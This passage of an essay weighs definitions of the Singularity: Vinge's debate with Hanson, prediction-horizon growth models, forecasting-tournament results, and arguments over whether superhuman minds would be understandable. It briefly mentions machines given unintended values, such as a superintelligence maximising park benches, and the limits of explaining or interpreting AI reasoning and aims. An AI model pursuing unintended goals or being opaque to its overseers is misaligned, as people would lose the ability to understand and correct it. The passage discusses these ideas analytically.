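Bostrom recognized that someone might know which values would win and still be unable to calculate what the world would then look like, or to imagine living in it. He also saw that the makers might give the machine values they did not intend. Nobody has been able to test any of these predictions. But they show what an argument about the aftermath looks like, and people can only have such an argument if they reject the strong claim.

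Even a creature that understands nothing can make successful predictions. Vinge liked to compare people facing superhuman minds with goldfish facing people. In a debate with colleagues, the programmer Hal Finney considered insects instead. A butterfly instinctively avoids large animals, which usually keeps people from catching it. Lice and cockroaches have lived off people for thousands of years. These insects' instincts fit the few facts about human behaviour that affect them. People might likewise foresee the parts of superhuman behaviour that matter most to them while missing nearly all the rest.

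### What Vinge gave up in 1998

The 34 people on Hanson's invitation list included I. J. Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson, but these three did not comment. The thirteen who did included the science fiction writers Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick, along with Bostrom, Sandberg, More and Yudkowsky. Vinge noticed that this group mostly accepted that machines might equal human minds, whereas other people usually told him they never would. The group's most frequent complaint was about his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

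Hanson pressed this complaint hardest. He argued that the future becomes gradually harder to foresee, as it always has, with no point at which prediction suddenly fails. He thought that many clever people had stopped thinking past a certain date because the future beyond it was called "unknowable", and that some of Vinge's admirers scolded others for trying. He asked Vinge to disavow the idea of an opaque wall and to rebuke those admirers.

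Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He now thought that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human one. It would have extraordinarily good intuition, because unconscious processes would sort through vast amounts of information for it. People can imagine such a creature fairly easily, since most of what goes on in their own heads is unconscious too.

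Vinge still defended a "mild form" of the claim, in which progress after superhuman minds appear is different in kind from past progress and harder to know about. He added that if the transition were slow, speculation about superhumans would be a matter of life and death. This is close to Bostrom's point about steering.

Once the public debate began, Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally. The remaining dispute was about timing. Hanson said most thoughtful people would accept that over a billion years our descendants might create superhuman minds and a world we would find very hard to picture. Vinge expected this to take a few decades, with most of the change coming in the last few years.

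Hanson wanted an argument for this. He took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up when the processors that do the thinking speed up, and he gave two counterexamples. Progress had become far quicker over the past hundred thousand years, although brains ran at the same speed. The general pace of progress had also barely changed during the twentieth century, even though computers became far faster. Finney answered that computers might still have been too weak to make much difference, and that the effect could appear once they passed some threshold.

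Vinge did not take up the challenge. In a post of 16 September, he restated his two points about superhuman minds and less understandable progress, and said that they did not restrict what the post-human world might be like. He said he would bet first on a very abrupt takeoff. His second bet was no Singularity at all, because people might never learn to manage complex software. Hanson then gave up because he had decided that Vinge's concept and analysis were too vague to keep a discussion focused.

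### If people can only know less

Vinge's mild form, in which the future merely becomes harder to predict, is much easier to believe than the opaque wall but much less useful as a definition. A wall would mark a definite point, whereas the mild form needs a threshold for how much harder prediction must become before the Singularity counts as having happened. That threshold should also be one that several earlier events don't meet.

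The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the future course of history, at least so far as it depends on new knowledge. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because stating tomorrow's discovery today would mean making it today. This argument applies whether or not machines are involved. Popper did not rule out more modest forecasts, such as an economist's prediction that certain conditions will lead to certain developments.

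The argument resembles the one about chess. Nobody can state a discovery without having already made it, just as nobody can name the best move without having already found it. In both cases, the result may still be predictable when the details are not. For decades, engineers used Moore's Law to forecast how many components would fit on a chip, years before anyone knew how to fit them.

If Popper was right, the limit he described applied in 1700 and will apply to superintelligent machines, which will not be able to predict their own discoveries either. It therefore does not single out any date. It could matter more at some times than at others, because forecasts go out of date sooner when discoveries come quickly.

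Industrialisation was one such time. For thousands of years most people farmed, and they could safely assume that most of their grandchildren would too. In 1798 the economist Thomas Malthus argued that population growth would tend to keep ordinary people close to subsistence. This was a reasonable description of the past, but over the following century England's population more than tripled while living standards rose. Yampolskiy quotes an Arbital passage that makes a similar point over a longer period, saying that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen the options open to people in the twentieth, although both had the same kind of brain.

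In his 2005 talk, Vinge listed fire, agriculture and the printing press as possible comparisons, and suggested that the closest might be the rise of humans within the animal kingdom. He could therefore argue that the Singularity would be unique because it would be the *largest* loss of predictability in human history, with industrialisation a distant second. But the reason for expecting so large a loss is that superhuman minds would cause it, so this definition again depends mostly on superintelligence.

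Predictability can also be lost without the other things people associate with the Singularity. In the 1998 debate, Damien Sullivan took the Singularity to mean a stage of progress past which science fiction writers can no longer imagine stories. He wrote that human beings dissolving into an inhuman soup of thinking abilities would qualify, even if economists saw only a modest rise in national income.

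### Horizons that move and walls that stay

Michael Lorrey, another participant in the debate among Finney and colleagues, concluded that a singularity is only the limit of how far ahead someone can see, and that nobody will ever reach it. As people approach it, they become more capable and see further, so the limit moves ahead of them. Others living at the same time may already find the world of those further ahead incomprehensible. This relative claim explains why two people can disagree about whether the future is foreseeable without either being wrong.

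Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would do better to call the singularity a horizon. He preferred "singularity" for everyone else, partly because the change would probably be too great for the natural flexibility of the human mind. He also thought "horizon" suggests a traveller who stays the same person. An embryo changes so much in becoming a child that it would be odd to say it had travelled over a horizon.

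Whether the prediction horizon keeps moving ahead depends partly on how technology grows. In a simple model, forecasts about a given subject stay useful until technology has doubled k times. Let k be 3, so that a forecast stops being useful once technology is eight times as advanced, on whatever scale we are using, and let the first doubling take ten years.

Under exponential growth with a doubling time of ten years, a forecast always covers the next thirty years, whether someone makes it now or a century from now. The horizon moves forward one year each year, much as Lorrey described.

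Hyperbolic growth makes technology proportional to 1/(t\* − t), where t is the present and t\* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. For technology to double, the time left before t\* must halve. After k doublings the time left is (t\* − t)/2^k, so a forecast made at time t covers

(t\* − t)(1 − 2^−k) years.

With k = 3, this is seven-eighths of the time left. The second bracket is always less than 1, so even better forecasts cannot reach t\*. If forecasts lasted for twenty doublings instead of three, someone twenty years before t\* could forecast up to about ten minutes before it.

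The table shows the last year a forecast covers in each case, with k = 3 and t\* at year 20. It also includes Kurzweil's double exponential growth, again with a first doubling of ten years.

| Year of the forecast | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 40 | 23.2 | 18.75 |
| 15 | 45 | 25.4 | 19.4 |
| 19 | 49 | 27.5 | 19.9 |
| 50 | 80 | 51.3 | no value |
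| 100 | 130 | 100.04 | no value |

Under double exponential growth, foresight shrinks from twenty years to about fifteen days over a century. People would surely notice, but the horizon still moves forward, and every date comes into view shortly before it arrives. The same is true of any growth that stays finite, because the number of doublings between the present and any later date is finite and falls to zero as the date approaches. Singular growth fits infinitely many doublings into the time before t\*, so foresight that extends a fixed number of doublings ahead never reaches t\*. In this model, only singular growth sets a fixed limit on prediction.

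So Kurzweil was right when he told More that a wall would require infinite change, but only about one kind of wall, not about horizons in general. A fixed wall might also have another cause, such as the arrival of minds that nobody can understand, but a growth curve alone would not show that such a wall existed.

Even the hyperbolic wall disappears if the growth stops, as any real growth would. Suppose that technology levels off after ten doublings, about a week before year 20, when it is 1,024 times as advanced as at the start. A forecaster who knew this was coming could see past it from three doublings earlier, about eight weeks before year 20. A forecast made then would never expire, because technology would not double three more times. This resembles the burst and plateau, in which people lose sight of the future for a while and then recover it.

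The assumption that forecasts last for a fixed number of doublings is a simplification. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead however quickly computers improve, while a forecast about software might fail within one doubling. Each observer therefore has many prediction horizons, and some may be getting closer while others stay the same distance away.

### Is forecasting getting worse?

If the period that today's forecasters can predict were getting shorter, their record should show it, probably first on AI. The fullest evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the institute asked 169 people to predict developments in AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and other fields. Some were experts in these fields, and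 others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction on many subjects. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

Both groups had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that they had assigned to the results AI actually achieved:

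| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These are poor forecasts, but their errors are related. Better language models raised all four results, so a forecaster who underestimated the models would have been wrong about all of them. The errors also ran in one direction, and forecasters can correct for a consistent bias. If prediction had become impossible, they would not know which way to adjust.

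The same people also did badly on subjects unrelated to the singularity. They expected green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, to get much cheaper. The median superforecaster predicted a 2024 price of $4.50 per kilogram and the median expert $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air, the median forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high. A large error may therefore just mean that technology is hard to predict, which is consistent with Popper's view.

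Across all 38 questions, individual experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group did better than simply assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. So in 2022 people predicted some parts of the next three years well and others poorly.

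The tournament can't be used to measure whether forecasting is getting *worse*, because everyone made these predictions in the same few months. Researchers would have to ask the same kind of question every year, always the same length of time ahead, and compare the scores. If AI forecasts got worse while forecasts about hydrogen did not, that would be evidence that the prediction horizon for AI is shrinking. More recent surveys show how much forecasters disagree and change their minds, which is weaker evidence.

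In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public about the length of software task, in hours of an expert's time, that an AI system can complete with 80% success, a measure devised by the evaluation group METR. The figure was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the groups' median forecasts for the end of the year were close together, at 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The groups disagreed much more about when the figure would reach eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037. Eight hours is only about two and a half doublings away from 1.5, so on this question the groups began to disagree badly after a little more than one doubling. Superforecasters had also gone from being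 more sceptical than experts about AI benchmarks to being slightly less sceptical.

Professional AI forecasters have moved their estimates both later and earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters' dates for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Forecasters should revise their estimates when they get new evidence, but an estimate that moves by more than a year in one quarter, after moving the other way the year before, should not be treated as precise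 to the year.

Machines might eventually extend these horizons. If an AI system forecasts better than any person, the date at which prediction fails will be later for people who can consult it than for people who can't. No AI system had reached that level by mid-2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives the results of four quarterly comparisons between AI bots and professional human forecasters, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. The bots scored below the professionals every time, by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points, although the second gap was small enough to be chance. The professionals were still ahead of every individual bot on the 2026 leaderboard.

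The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

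## Can it be defined as the arrival of minds we cannot understand?

Failing to predict something is different from failing to understand it. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses of the Moon from a pattern that repeats about every eighteen years, but they did not know that the Earth's shadow caused them. Geologists understand how the rock on either side of a fault sticks, bends and slips, but they can't say on which day an earthquake will happen.

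Vinge drew this distinction in a *Wired* interview, *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012). He said that inventions had always had unexpected consequences, but that people could understand them once they saw them. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to the twenty-first century, he would understand it within a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Vinge thought that once machines had surpassed people, people would be as unable to understand the world as the goldfish.

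Defining the Singularity as the arrival of minds we cannot understand works better than defining it as the point where prediction fails. Twain could not have foreseen smartphones, so anyone who defines the Singularity by prediction has to explain why the twentieth century was not one. A definition based on understanding excludes the twentieth century, because Twain would have come to understand its technology. But the definition has to specify what people would fail to understand about the new minds.

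### Three things to understand about a mind

There are at least three candidates:

- *Experience*: what it is like to be that mind, if it is like anything.
- *Reasoning*: how the mind reached a particular result.
- *Character*: what kind of mind it is and what it is trying to achieve.

Someone can understand one of these without the others. In 1974 the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that no amount of science would tell people what it is like to be a bat, which finds its way by echoes. But zoologists know what bats hunt and how they catch it. A beginner watching a chess grandmaster knows what the grandmaster wants but can't follow the reasoning. A jury may reconstruct every step of a murderer's plan and still not know what he hoped to gain.

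In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom granted that posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but only in the sense that we could not imagine how their bliss would feel. This is too weak a test to define the Singularity, because we cannot imagine what bats experience either, and bats have existed for some fifty million years.

In the same comment, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. Its character would be simple enough for a child to understand, though perhaps nobody could follow its reasoning about the engineering.

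### Goldfish and fast dogs

Vinge was not always sure which animal to compare people with. In the 1998 debate among Finney and colleagues, he wrote that the change would probably be as large as the difference between a human and "a chimpanzee (or a goldfish)". These comparisons are very different, because a chimpanzee understands a little of human character and a goldfish doesn't. A chimpanzee can tell that a person is reaching for a banana, for example, although it could no more follow a human proof than a goldfish could.

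Vinge's main argument for so wide a gap is in his 1993 paper, which distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind. A *weakly superhuman* mind thinks like a person but faster. If it ran a million times faster than its human keepers, it would live through about 2,700 years during one of their days. The keepers could never keep up, but all its thoughts would be of a kind that people have. They would be like a historian who has too many documents to read but can understand any page he picks out.

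A *strongly superhuman* mind would differ from a human mind in more than speed. Vinge asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and to consider whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. He clearly thought it would not, unless someone rewired the dog's mind first. The example shows that minds can differ in ways that have nothing to do with speed, but it doesn't show that any such differences exist between human minds and superhuman ones.

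Vinge did try to describe what strongly superhuman minds might be like. They could exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, copy and merge pieces of their egos, and grow or shrink the self to suit the problem. He thought human ideas of good and evil would fit them badly, because those ideas assume separate, unchanging minds. In a 1996 essay attached to his replies in Hanson's symposium, he compared a world of such minds with bacteria and business corporations. Bacteria swap genes across species, so solutions evolved by the losers survive. Companies likewise merge, split up and inherit the knowledge of failed rivals. Vinge imagined many minds combining to work on a very hard problem and then breaking up into smaller ones, perhaps of human size.

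These minds are strange, but Vinge has just explained them. His readers may not be able to imagine being such a mind or follow its reasoning, but they have learned a good deal about its character.

In the same replies he raised a more extreme possibility, that people might not recognise a superhuman mind as a mind and might take it for another force of nature. That would be a complete failure to understand its character, but it makes a poor definition of the Singularity because no human could tell that it had happened.

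Vinge also limited the claim to people who do not enhance their intelligence. In the 2012 interview he said that people who had amplified their intelligence with computers would find the new world intelligible. A friend in robotics had told him that the new world would be intelligible to anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", and that he, the friend, intended to ride it.

### Hanson's reply

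Hanson thought that Vinge had ranked goldfish, people and posthumans on a single scale of intelligence and had assumed that no creature can understand another much higher up. He replied that understanding depends mainly on whether a mind can handle abstract ideas, and then on how much it knows about minds. Goldfish don't understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People acquired general language long ago and have since developed computer science, neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour, which help them understand minds unlike their own.

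Hanson pointed out that theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express almost anything, and very restricted ones. He considered even a stupid computer program general, because it can take in nearly anything that someone spells out in enough detail. He accepted that the best account of future minds might need concepts that nobody has developed yet, but he saw no reason why people could not develop those concepts or understand them if someone explained them. People had learned a lot about quantum computers, for example, within a few years of taking them seriously.

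Vinge admitted that he could not refute this. To defend the goldfish comparison, he would have needed a second threshold above general language, as important as the one between fish and people, and he had no example of one.

Hanson's argument is more convincing about understanding a mind's character than about following its reasoning. A person may know what sort of mind they are dealing with and still be unable to follow a million-page deduction. Hanson's answer was that individuals can handle only so much complexity but humanity as a whole has no such limit, since groups already understand things that none of their members do. Whether this means that "we" understand them depends on whether a group's understanding is enough or an individual must understand them too.

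### The universality argument

In a 1998 comment on Vinge, Damien Sullivan made the bolder argument that no thought is beyond human reach. A superhuman mind might find our most advanced theorems as obvious as counting, he wrote, but a broad-minded human with enough time could still understand the further truths it discovered. He compared the gap between such a mind and ours to the gap between computers with large and small memories. A difference in kind would be like that between any computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no sign that a higher mind could differ from ours in that way. He added that he might never know if he was wrong.

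The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, gave the argument its best-known form. According to Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, people have no reason to fear that intelligent machines will be to them as they are to insects. The argument has four steps:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. A small set of elementary operations is enough for every possible computation. A computer that can perform them is *universal*, which means that it can imitate any other computer.
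3. The human brain can perform these operations.
4. People can therefore think anything that a machine can think, subject only to limits of speed and memory, and technology can raise both.

The last step is the doubtful one. Some philosophers reject the first, but anyone who expects superhuman computers has to accept something close to it. The second is an established result that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936. The third is also sound, provided the person has enough paper.

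Deutsch also follows Popper in holding that all new knowledge comes from guessing and then criticising the guesses. He concludes that any mind that creates knowledge must work in fundamentally the same way as ours, and that people can understand it with familiar ideas such as culture, creativity, disobedience and morality. He does not think this would make it predictable, because no one could prove what such a mind will never think without running it.

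### Carrying out steps without understanding them

*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains a simple objection to the fourth step. One contributor says that in kindergarten he could have learned the symbol-shuffling that logic requires, so he could have carried out any computation. But he would have had no idea why he was doing it or how it related to anything else. If he had forgotten part of it, he could not have worked it out again and might not even have noticed.

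The philosopher John Searle had made a similar point in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. The man gives sensible written answers to questions in Chinese without understanding them. Searle's critics often reply that the man is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. This reply may save the claim that computers can understand things, but it further weakens the case for universality. If a person worked through a superhuman mind's computations by hand, the whole system might understand the result while the person did not.

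The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that some ideas may be as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch replies that if grasping an idea took special hardware, that hardware could only be another device for computing signals, so engineers could build an artificial version and connect it to a brain that lacked it. He makes the same argument about the capacity for love.

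But someone with such a device in their head is one of Vinge's amplified people, whom Vinge never expected to be baffled. So the two men agree, despite their slogans, that sufficiently enhanced people could keep up. They disagree about whether more speed and memory would be enough, or whether people would need rewiring, as the dog would.

### Too little time and memory

People also have limited time. A modern AI chip can carry out about a million billion operations a second. A person doing one operation a second without sleeping would need about 32 million years to repeat one second of the chip's work.

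People rarely understand things by repeating every step. A programmer can see why a method of sorting names works without following it through a billion names, because a short explanation covers every case. So a human can understand a superhuman mind's result if it has a short enough explanation, but the universality argument doesn't guarantee that one exists.

Patel doubted that anyone could easily expand the speed and memory of a human brain. He also asked whether all people can understand what the cleverest can. He said that in one American survey, between 21% and 24% of adults were at the lowest level of literacy, at which people have trouble finding the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch answered that they could. He thought that in a group that large, the obstacle must be culture and motivation rather than the brain. He gave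 the example of a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it.

Patel was not convinced, partly because identical twins raised in different families tend to have very similar IQ scores. Deutsch replied that the studies might have missed some other factor that such twins share. But even if Deutsch is right about brains, he has shown only that people *could* follow the machines' thinking under suitable conditions. If almost nobody ever did, the world would still look much as Vinge expected.

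### Truths that may be closed to us

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that people might never grasp some truths, however much time they had. He called a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. Rats are closed to things that monkeys can grasp, and monkeys to things that people can. He saw no reason to think that people are the first animals without such limits.

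McGinn's example was whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. He argued that people learn about their own consciousness by looking inward, but can't learn anything about brain tissue that way. When they observe the brain, they find only more tissue, never the link to experience. He concluded that the link is perfectly natural and that a different sort of mind might find it simple.

This does not contradict Turing's result, because a machine can process symbols for a property without having the concept. It does contradict Deutsch, who thinks that people can explain anything that anyone can. But in a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he grants that there could be other levels of universality and says he only "tentatively" assumes that there are none.

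Evidence for closure is hard to find. Nobody can state an idea that people are unable to grasp, and an unsolved problem may just be hard. It might be good evidence if a superhuman mind solved McGinn's problem, tried for years to explain the answer and could not get anyone to understand it. Even then, people might suspect that it was a bad teacher or did not want to succeed.

Yampolskiy reaches a similar conclusion without relying on hidden properties. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that advanced AI systems will be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people will not understand some of the explanations the systems do give. A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, contains billions of adjustable numbers. A complete explanation of one decision would have to include every number that affected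 it, which is more than anyone could understand. A shorter explanation would be understandable only because it omitted some of that information.

He is right that no explanation of such a decision can be both complete and short enough to grasp, but completeness is a very demanding standard. Nobody can completely explain why a friend chose tea over coffee, since that would involve billions of brain cells, yet "she doesn't sleep well after coffee" may be all anyone needs to know. The argument is also about reasoning and has little bearing on character. And because it applies to ordinary language models, it cannot mark when superhuman minds arrive.

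### Machine proofs and human readers

Mathematics is a good test of these claims because people can check whether a result is right before they understand it. Fortune (2026) reported in July on an AI disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard works on Lean, a computer language in which a machine checks every step of a proof. He said Lean had already checked the disproof by the time he woke up.

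Mathematicians usually want understanding as well as certainty. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis quotes the geometer Bill Thurston, who said that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis recalls that he never wrote down his own best theorem, because the proof came to him after he had left academia and founded a machine-learning startup, and he knew he would be too busy. He had understanding without a checked proof, whereas a machine check can give mathematicians a proof they know is correct but don't understand.

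In several cases during 2026, people came to understand what a machine had found. The most striking case involves two problems in computer science. One, called 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and researchers had long assumed that nobody could lower the exponent. They had made a similar assumption, with an exponent of 3, about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. An internal Anthropic model proved both assumptions wrong. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the model's proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. They probably could not have done this without understanding the proof.

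*Even more on AI and math* describes a similar case on a smaller scale. After AI had apparently solved one of the writer's open problems, he found his own proof, which was easier, slightly stronger and only two pages long. He could keep it in his head, though he noted that people usually find this easier with their own proofs. Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* describes mathematicians who took inspiration from a GPT model's refutation of the unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. They built a counterexample to a different conjecture and did almost all of the work themselves.

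Some machine discoveries are also easier to understand than to find. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) lists a "simple, easy-to-describe" non-sofic group among OpenAI's new results. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and it is non-sofic if no finite collections of rearrangements imitate it well. Specialists had looked for one for years, and they could understand this one once a machine had found it.

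The Unique Games Conjecture is a harder case. It concerns puzzles made of many rules, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture says that no efficient method can reliably distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can be satisfied at once from those in which almost none can, unless a whole class of famously hard problems can also be solved efficiently. OpenAI released an AI proof of it in October 2026, with a version for the proof assistant Lean. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Mathematicians are still working through it, but they know that it is correct and specialists can already tell which part is new, so they understand far more of it than a goldfish could.

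All this evidence is about reasoning, and it mostly favours Hanson. But it covers only part of how the models reached their results, because a proof shows why a statement is true and not how anyone came to think of it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams understood the argument, but this did not tell them why the model tried that approach rather than others. People have the same difficulty with human mathematicians, who often can't say where an idea came from.

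There are two more reasons for caution. First, people hear about the proofs that someone managed to simplify, while fewer essays would be written about a proof that readers could not understand. Second, people chose the problems and stated them in human concepts. In the summer of 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge quoted OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company's Astra model was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures. A machine that developed its own branch of mathematics, for its own reasons, would be a better test of whether people can follow strong superhumanity.

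### Reading a network from the inside

Researchers in *interpretability* try to find out how an AI model works by examining its internal parts. The smallest are its neurons, simple units that each produce a number. For years, the standard view was that a single neuron mixes several unrelated concepts and so makes little sense by itself.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). He estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if we count a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. The claims differ slightly, since a neuron could have several jobs but do only one at a time.

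Even if Cammarata is right, understanding individual neurons would be only a first step toward understanding the model's reasoning. Someone who knows every word in a contract can still miss what it commits them to, because that depends on how the clauses combine. Researchers would also have to work out how millions of neurons act together and how those combinations produce the model's aims. Knowing what each neuron does would not settle whether the model has any experience.

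In his 1998 replies, Vinge suggested that for very large systems to work at all, their makers might have to give up conventional software engineering for methods closer to biology. He wrote that within ten or fifteen years, the most powerful systems might be best described as animals, and he took this as a sign that the Singularity was on its way. Engineers do now train neural networks rather than write their rules by hand, and then study them much as biologists study an organism. But this does not make the networks incomprehensible, since biologists have learned a great deal about animals even though nobody designed them.

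### Companies nobody understands

Large institutions, if they count as minds, are already incomprehensible in the sense that no single person can follow their reasoning. The chief executive of the company that makes Sullivan's Boeing 747, for example, relies on thousands of engineers who each understand part of the aeroplane. Still, most people have a fair idea of what such a company is and what it wants.

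The table compares several minds, or things that resemble minds, by what people can understand about each.

| | Experience | Reasoning | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat | No | Largely | Yes |
| Aircraft company | Probably has none | Not one person, but a group can | Mostly |
| Leading AI model in 2026 | Nobody knows whether it has any | Often its arguments, seldom how it found them | Partly |
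| Strongly superhuman mind | Probably not | Disputed | Disputed |

Understanding is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on who is trying, for how long and with what help. A definition of the Singularity based on understanding has to pick a point on this scale. If it requires only that one unaided person cannot follow a mind's reasoning, the Singularity happened long ago. A strict version would require that no group of people could understand either the mind's reasoning or its character, even with computers and a patient explanation. That would be a real change, and nothing in the evidence from 2026 comes near it. But the strict version is very difficult to test, because people who have failed to understand a mind for ten years might still succeed later.

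This definition also has the odd consequence that superintelligence could arrive without the Singularity, just because the machine was helpful. A mind that surpassed people at nearly everything would presumably surpass them at teaching. People, unlike goldfish, can learn from a good teacher, and a superintelligence that wanted them to understand it might explain itself better than most human experts can.

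A system can also become incomprehensible without being clever. In his replies to David Brin, Vinge imagined a future in which progress stops and people live with the programs they have inherited. He joked that ten thousand years of legacy software was almost as intimidating as anything else in the discussion. Such a civilisation would depend on software that nobody understood, even though it contained no superhuman mind.

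## Which growth curves contain a singularity?

Writers who place the Singularity on a growth curve make a claim that is unusually easy to test. Anyone can check mathematically whether a curve reaches infinity, because the answer depends only on the curve's formula, whereas predictability and comprehensibility depend on the people trying to predict or understand.

### Exponential growth has no special point

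Suppose a quantity doubles every year. Ten years from any date it will be 1,024 times as large, because

2^(t + 10) = 2^10 × 2^t = 1,024 × 2^t.

This holds for every value of t, so a chart of any decade has exactly the same shape as a chart of the decade before, with numbers 1,024 times larger on the vertical axis. An exponential has no year in which it takes off, because any feature of the curve's shape in one year would appear in every other year too.

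Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the pace of technological change and the power of information technology were both starting to reach the "knee of the curve", after which growth quickly becomes explosive. But the position of the knee depends on where the chart ends. If a quantity doubles every year, a chart of the first ten years shows it at only 3% of its final height in year 5, and the curve seems to turn upwards at about year 7. On a chart of the first twenty years, year 10 is at a thousandth of the final height and looks flat, and the bend is at about year 17. If the knee is defined as the point where the curve reaches a tenth of the chart's height, it is always 3.3 doublings from the right-hand edge. A blog post about Kurzweil's book, *singularity is near* (2005), adds that people will therefore always think the knee has only just happened. The writer Kevin Kelly made the same complaint on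 his blog, The Technium, where he wrote that the point at which an exponential appears to shoot up to infinity is always "just about now".

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil accepts that the curve looks the same everywhere but argues that its consequences change along the way. When the internet grew from 10 million computers to 20 million, then 40 and 80 million, the curve looked just as it had ten years earlier, but the effect on the world was much greater. This is a good defence of the idea that something important can happen partway along an exponential. But when it happens depends on facts about the world, such as how many people a network needs before shops and banks want to use it. Kurzweil would need to show what a given amount of computing makes possible, which he can't do by extending the curve.

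A knee can also have a fixed position if growth has a ceiling. Modis (2011) argues in *There Will Be No Singularity* that every real exponential is the early part of an S-shaped curve, and that its knee can come no later than about 13% of the way to the ceiling. A forecaster would have to know the ceiling to find the knee, but the early part of the curve gives almost no information about where the ceiling is.

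In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh raises two mathematical quibbles about the Singularity. Many believers argue only for exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity, and exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up means multiplying by the same amount. Walsh then defines the technological singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, so the event he argues against has no mathematical singularity either.

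Kurzweil sometimes blurs this difference. In the *Singularity is Near Epilogue*, he suggests that if future intelligence could create and colonise other universes, it could exceed any finite level, and he says the same is true of mathematical singularities. But an exponential also exceeds any finite level if it continues for long enough, whereas a quantity with a singularity exceeds all of them before a fixed date.

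### When growth reaches infinity

The philosopher Toby Ord has worked out in detail what such growth requires. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists often use:

dA/dt = kA^r.

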